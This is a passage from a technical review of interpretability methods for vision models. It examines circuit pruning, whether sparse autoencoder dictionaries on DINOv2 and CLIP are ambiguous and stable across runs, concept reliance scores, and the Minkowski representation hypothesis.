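On a base-size vision transformer, the resulting circuits kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many for similar accuracy. But all the test images belong to the target class, so this result doesn't show that a zebra circuit would reject an image of a horse. The background is the same in both copies, so connections that carry only background evidence are left out of the circuits. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, but the circuits therefore can't be used to tell whether the classifier relies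 on the background.

The size of a circuit depends on the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each class to keep more than 80% of the original performance. For the vision transformer, the threshold ranged from 0.016 for the miniature poodle to 0.072 for the garbage truck, and the standard poodle's was almost four times the miniature poodle's. So a smaller circuit for one class doesn't necessarily mean the network recognises that class in a simpler way.

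Repeating the procedure with other images of the same class gives a different circuit. The overlap between runs, measured as shared connections divided by all distinct connections, was typically 0.6 to 0.8. Two 100-connection circuits with an overlap of 0.6 share 75 connections. About a third of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the network, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Image sampling also contributes, since the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128. Pruning one connection at a time makes redundancy especially hard to see in a single circuit. If either of two connections is enough, the procedure removes the first one it tries and must then keep the other, so the remaining connection looks essential.

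## Testing the dictionary: do the scored concepts hold up?

A reliance score depends on the codes and atoms that go into it, and neither is fully determined by the network. Ears (1, 0), snow (0, 1) and daylight (0.6, 0.8) have already illustrated how two dictionaries can split one activation differently. A single dictionary with all three atoms has the same ambiguity. With the rabbit weights still at (2, −1):

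| Codes (ears, snow, daylight) | Activation | Contributions to the rabbit logit | Rabbit logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, −0.8, 0) | 0.4 |

The codes differ by (0.6, 0.8, −1), which adds nothing to the activation. In general, any change v to the codes with vD = 0 leaves the activation unchanged. It also leaves every logit unchanged, since vW′ = vDWᵀ = 0, although it can alter all the contributions that add up to a logit. A dictionary of c atoms in d dimensions has at least c − d independent changes of this kind, so one with 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions has at least 31,232.

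Requiring codes to be zero or positive limits how far such changes can go. In the example, ears and snow can replace daylight only until the daylight code reaches zero, so the valid codes form a line segment between the two rows of the table. Sparsity narrows the choice further. If a code may use only one atom, only the daylight version remains. (It could still be the wrong one, if the picture really shows ears against snow.)

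Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, point to a classical result that guarantees a unique sparse code when few atoms are active and the atoms are distinct enough. The usual condition is

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where k is the number of active atoms and μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. For eight active atoms, μ must be below 1/15, or about 0.07. The DINOv2 dictionary contains pairs of nearly opposite atoms, so its μ is close to 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

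Exact ties between sparse codes are probably still rare. Two different eight-atom codes can give the same activation only if the atoms involved (at most 16) are linearly dependent, which would be unusual in 768 dimensions. Near-ties are more of a concern because the dictionary leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained, so several sets of eight atoms may fit a token almost equally well.

The autoencoder's encoder computes one of these codes in a single pass, and it isn't always the best one. Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with known codes. For a standard autoencoder with 3,072 atoms, the average correlation between computed and true codes was 0.83. Keeping the same atoms but solving for each activation's codes separately raised the correlation to 0.975. Reliance scores can therefore depend on how the codes are computed, even if the network, the probe and the atoms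 stay the same.

### Split and opposed concepts

Splitting a concept into several atoms can lower its rank. In the rabbit-face example, suppose a single atom for rabbit faces has an alignment of 2 and an expected code of 0.6 on rabbit images, for a score of 1.2. A larger dictionary might have separate atoms for faces turned left, turned right and seen from the front, each with the same alignment and each active on a third of the images. Each would have an expected code of 0.2 and a score of 0.4, so a grass concept with a score of 0.5 would outrank all three. The three scores still add up to 1.2, because the probe relies on rabbit faces as much as before.

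Choi and colleagues found a case of this splitting in CLIP. Their method learned one atom for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 atoms. In a dictionary of 12,288 atoms, which also allowed more active codes, six atoms resembled it, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75. These responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. If the six shared the original atom's contribution equally, each would get a sixth of its score. Two ordinary autoencoders kept a nearly identical retriever atom at both sizes, so splitting depends on the training method as well as dictionary size.

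Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace some of the splitting to the autoencoders' training loss, which stays the same when an image's patches are shuffled together with their codes. The loss therefore does not favor one atom that covers a whole lawn over several atoms that each cover scattered pieces of it. If a grass atom misses half of the lawn patches, its expected code is roughly half what it should be.

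Their remedy splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which the encoder estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for the rest. They tested it on DINOv2 with labelled scenes, comparing the best atom for each class with a linear probe trained to detect that class. They scored both with F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms. For one common type of autoencoder, the best atoms' score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's.

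However, reconstruction got worse, with R² falling by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for the finest ones. This should matter less for an image classifier that averages the patches than for a segmentation probe, because averaging removes fine spatial variation anyway. The method could also help to explain Elsewhere concepts. Its training favours similar codes on neighbouring patches, so if the gap over the rabbit remained with this method, it would be less likely to be an artefact of the autoencoder.

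Opposed atoms also make the codes ambiguous. If the atoms for "white shirt" and "black shirt" are exact opposites, raising both codes by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Codes of 1 and 0 then give the same activation as codes of 6 and 5, and only sparsity rules out the larger pair. With alignments of 0.5 and −0.5, the larger pair would change the contributions from 0.5 and 0 to 3 and −2.5.

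Averages can also hide the effect of an opposed pair. If half of a class's images show white shirts and half show black ones, each with a code of 1, the two concepts score 0.25 and −0.25. Removing both leaves the average logit unchanged but changes each image's logit by 0.5. Opposed pairs also make dictionaries harder to compare. Fel and colleagues warn that cosine similarity can make opposed atoms look unrelated, although both lie on the same axis of meaning.

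### Training the dictionary again

If a concept belongs to DINOv2 and not to one run of the autoencoder, it should reappear when researchers train the autoencoder again. *Archetypal SAE* reports an average similarity between runs of about 0.5, which is too low for all the concepts to have reappeared. This average could mean that half of the concepts reappear and the other half are new, as Fel and colleagues assume as a first approximation, or that every concept has a counterpart that is only half similar. Fel and colleagues saw much the same instability when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data.

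They reported much more stable dictionaries when atoms were built from cluster centres. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that this stability comes from how the atoms are initialised. In the standard implementation, every archetypal run starts with the same cluster centres as its atoms, so two runs agree perfectly before training. The ordinary autoencoders they are compared with start from different random atoms.

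To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the same fixed start. On DINOv2, the average distance between matched atoms (one minus their cosine similarity) was:

| Autoencoder | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, fixed start | 0.068 |

So the fixed start alone made the atoms more similar across runs than the archetypal method did. Brzozowski and Chung also tried the archetypal method in a language model, with a different random start for each run. After 50 million tokens, the distance was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary autoencoder.

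The researchers also found that the measure overstates the similarity of any two dictionaries whose atoms stay near the cluster centres, unless the mean activation is subtracted first. DINOv2's activations are not centred on zero, so the cluster centres all point partly in the same direction. Their average cosine similarity to each other was 0.298, and it dropped to about zero after the subtraction.

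A fixed start still lets different research groups study the same atoms, but agreement between runs that share a start is weak evidence that the atoms reflect the network. It is unclear how far this criticism applies to the 32,000-concept dictionary, which Fel and colleagues describe in *Into the Rabbit Hull* as "initialized at random". If repeated training runs would start differently, the criticism doesn't apply, but there is also less reason to expect them to produce the same atoms.

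Choi and colleagues tried to make runs agree without fixing the start. Their method replaces the encoder and repeats three steps:

1. For each activation, search for the non-negative codes that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the codes.
2. Keep the atoms that this selects, and recompute their codes without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. Update the atoms, with an extra penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

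They compared runs with three random seeds on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models. Averaged over the four networks, matched atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and their codes had a correlation of 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages for six existing autoencoders. The strongest competitor for atoms was only 1.9% behind, while the strongest for codes was 13.3% behind. The improvement in codes matters for reliance because a score multiplies the alignment by the expected code.

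High agreement can also come from duplicate atoms. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar atoms, agreement between CLIP dictionaries rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates, compared with about one when the penalty was included. A concept with many duplicates is easy to find again in another run, but the duplicates split its score.

### Removing matched concepts

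Matched atoms can point in similar directions and still have different scores. Suppose an atom has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to a class's weight vector and 0.9 to its match from another run. The match's similarity to the weight vector can be anything from −0.15 to 0.69, so even the sign of its score could differ. If the difference between the atoms were random, that similarity would usually be near 0.27 in 768 dimensions. But the codes may also differ, since the two concepts can be active on different tokens.

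Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched concepts have the same effect on the network. Li trained five autoencoders for each setting, sampled 128 concepts from each, and matched every sampled concept with one in each of the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed each concept and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output tokens. If δ is the change from removing the original concept and δ′ the change from removing its match, the error is

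ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over a set of test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect. SigLIP, in the last row, is an image and text model similar to CLIP:

| Network and layer | Concepts in the dictionary | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
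| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

(Li used the second setting to develop the test and left it out of the main comparisons.)

The rise from layer 6 to layer 11 is encouraging for reliance scores, because the classifier takes its input from the end of the network. Less encouragingly, halving the number of concepts at layer 11 raised the share from 41% to 70%, which suggests that larger dictionaries may contain more concepts that don't recur. Extrapolating to the 32,000-concept dictionary would be risky, though, since Li trained on only 4,000 images and used a different method to make the codes sparse.

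A stricter test requires a concept to pass in all four other runs. Only 50 of the 640 sampled concepts met it at layer 6, compared with 368 in the smaller dictionary at layer 11.

Chance can't explain the passing pairs. When Li matched the sampled concepts with those of autoencoders whose atoms stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When the matches among trained concepts were shuffled, none of the 4,608 pairs passed either.

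A simple formula shows how pairs that look similar can fail. At the layer where Li removed the concepts, before later layers process the change, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the atoms, ρ is the cosine similarity of their codes across tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of the codes. If r is 1 and both similarities are 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, well above the limit. This calculation predicted the result at the network's output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings, so most failures already exist before the later layers run.

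Splitting explains only a few of these failures. If a concept from one run were split among several concepts in another, a weighted sum of those concepts should reproduce its effect. Li fitted such sums using all the concepts in the second dictionary, but the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the smaller dictionary at layer 11.

Li's test doesn't include a classifier, so it doesn't measure whether the ranking of concepts for "rabbit" would stay the same if the dictionary were retrained from a different random start. A direct check would train several dictionaries on DINOv2's last layer from different random starts, find the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class in each dictionary, and count how many of the ten closely match a concept in the other lists in both atom and codes.

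### Human labels and random baselines

Good reconstruction does not show that the atoms are meaningful. In Li's autoencoders with random atoms, training could change only the encoder. At layer 11 of DINOv2, with 3,072 atoms, these autoencoders still explained 89% of the variance, compared with 95.5% for those with trained atoms. However, they used 389 active concepts per token instead of 76. The figure of more than 88% for the 32,000-concept dictionary is therefore informative only because that dictionary averages just eight active concepts per token.

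Comparing concepts with human annotations gives a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for the concept whose presence across images matched it best. They also tried combinations of up to three concepts, adding one at a time to cover images the others missed. In the main experiments, on CLIP, combinations matched the labels better than single concepts for every type of autoencoder tested. This supports adding up the scores of related concepts before comparing them.

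A concept can match a label by coincidence, or because what it detects usually appears alongside what the label names. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast was plain or spotted, or whether a street had a car in it. They measured how reliably the matched concepts switched on or off between the two pictures.

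For one common type of autoencoder, trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. More concepts provide more chances of a good match, including accidental ones. The effect varied with the type of autoencoder. It may not carry over to a dictionary of patch tokens, because the dictionaries tested had at most 4,096 concepts and encoded one vector per image.

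Klotz and colleagues also ran their measures on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. The response to edited images dropped to nearly zero in both cases. An existing measure of whether each concept responds to a single kind of image hardly changed, so a good score on it is weak evidence that training found anything.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model in place of human labels. They divided each image into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. The language model received the captions for five images and a concept's activity in each square, then wrote an explanation of the concept. It used this explanation to predict the concept's activity in ten other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

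Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, R² ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the average explanation score was only 0.02 to 0.43. Standard measures of interpretability mostly did not correlate with each other or with this score. In one setting, shuffling the captions as a control lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carried relevant information. The evidence that people would agree with the language model is limited to two concepts and 14 usable images, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

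A meaningful concept can score low on this test. An Elsewhere concept probably would, because the caption for a square of lawn describes the grass, not the rabbit in another square. The edited images of Klotz and colleagues suit such concepts better, since erasing the rabbit should switch the Elsewhere concept off wherever in the picture it was active. Neither test involves a classifier, so neither measures a concept's effect on the logits, which may be large or absent whether or not the concept has a clear meaning.

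### What the missing 12% could contain

The DINOv2 dictionary leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could include many cues that matter for classification. A cue for one class is absent from nearly all images, so it accounts for very little of the total variance even if it is strong where it occurs.

Suppose each of the 768 coordinates has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 768 and the missing 12% is about 92. A cue that adds 10 units along one direction to every token in images of one class in 1,000, and nothing to other images, has a variance of about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The missing 12% could therefore contain about 900 such cues, almost one for every ImageNet class. If a cue's direction had an alignment of 0.5 with its class, the cue would add 5 to that class's logit, and no concept's score would include that contribution.

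An autoencoder would probably learn cues this strong, because each one would greatly reduce the error on the tokens where it occurs. The calculation shows only what R² can't rule out. Weaker cues and fine distinctions between similar classes are more likely to be missing from the dictionary. A cue may also have an atom in one training run and fall into the reconstruction error in another, so whether it gets a score could depend on the random seed.

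The class token needs a separate check because it affects the classifier far more than it affects R². If its variance is similar to that of the other tokens, a dictionary that explained none of it would lose only 1/261 of the total, or 0.4 percentage points. A dictionary with an overall R² of 88% could therefore explain the class token very poorly. Reporting R² separately for class, patch and register tokens would show whether it does.

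Researchers could also run the original probe on the reconstructed activations and count how many predictions change. Training a new probe on the reconstruction errors alone would show how much class information the dictionary missed, though not how much of that information the original classifier uses.

### Regions instead of directions

Another possible cause of the missing information, and of some of the splitting, is describing concepts as directions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues found several patterns that fit poorly with the linear representation hypothesis. Many atoms form clusters or opposed pairs instead of being nearly perpendicular, and a few positional concepts are active on every image. The researchers propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum of two shapes, which contains every sum of a point from one shape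 and a point from the other.

In this hypothesis, concepts come in families, and each family has a set of landmark points called archetypes. A token chooses a mixture of archetypes within each of a few families, and the mixtures add up. For example:

token = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 cat) + (0.9 brown + 0.1 white)

The amounts in each bracket are never negative and sum to one, so every mixture lies in the region between its archetypes. Attention produces this kind of structure because each head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds the heads' outputs together.

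A linear probe's logit would still be a sum of amounts times alignments, with archetypes in place of atoms. But it would no longer make sense to set one amount to zero without changing the others, because a token that becomes less brown has to become more of some other colour. The meaningful quantity is the effect of replacing one archetype with another, such as (white − brown) · w, where w is the class's weight vector.

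The alignments of individual archetypes would also be arbitrary. If we add any vector v to every animal archetype and subtract it from every colour archetype, v cancels out and the tokens stay the same, as long as each token uses both families. But if v · w = 1, every animal's alignment with the class rises by 1 and every colour's falls by 1. Only differences in alignment within a family stay the same.

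Even the number of families is uncertain. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, but also of three line segments, so activations that filled a hexagon could come from two families with three archetypes each or from three families with two each. Fel and colleagues show that the activations of a single layer generally don't determine a unique decomposition. They suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might provide the missing information.

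They call their evidence for the hypothesis preliminary, and it has three parts:

- Straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths that go through neighbouring tokens stay close to it.
- Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image reconstruct its tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder does.
- After clustering, the archetypes fall into groups that tend to be active together.

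Each result has other possible explanations. A path through real tokens stays near real tokens by construction, and straight lines would also leave many other curved shapes. The ten archetypes are specific to one image, while the autoencoder must use the same atoms for every image. The archetype test also covers only a single family, so it doesn't show that families add together. Sorting archetypes by cluster can make groups look more distinct than they are. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of geometry could produce these patterns.

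Their decision to keep the linear dictionary as a "working baseline" is reasonable. A linear classifier responds to directions whatever shape the concepts have, and the dictionary splits the logit exactly, apart from the reconstruction error. Directions have also been useful in experiments. For example, suppressing a blue-feather concept changed a blue jay into a similar bird without blue. The Minkowski hypothesis doesn't yet provide a practical method for finding DINOv2's families of archetypes.

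The two hypotheses do make different predictions about large edits. Strengthening a concept should keep increasing its effect if the concept is a direction, but if it is a region, the effect should level off or reverse once the activation passes the archetype. Researchers can't test this at the last layer with a linear probe's logit, because the logit rises in proportion to the code however large the code becomes. They would have to strengthen the concept in an earlier layer and measure how the network's output changes.
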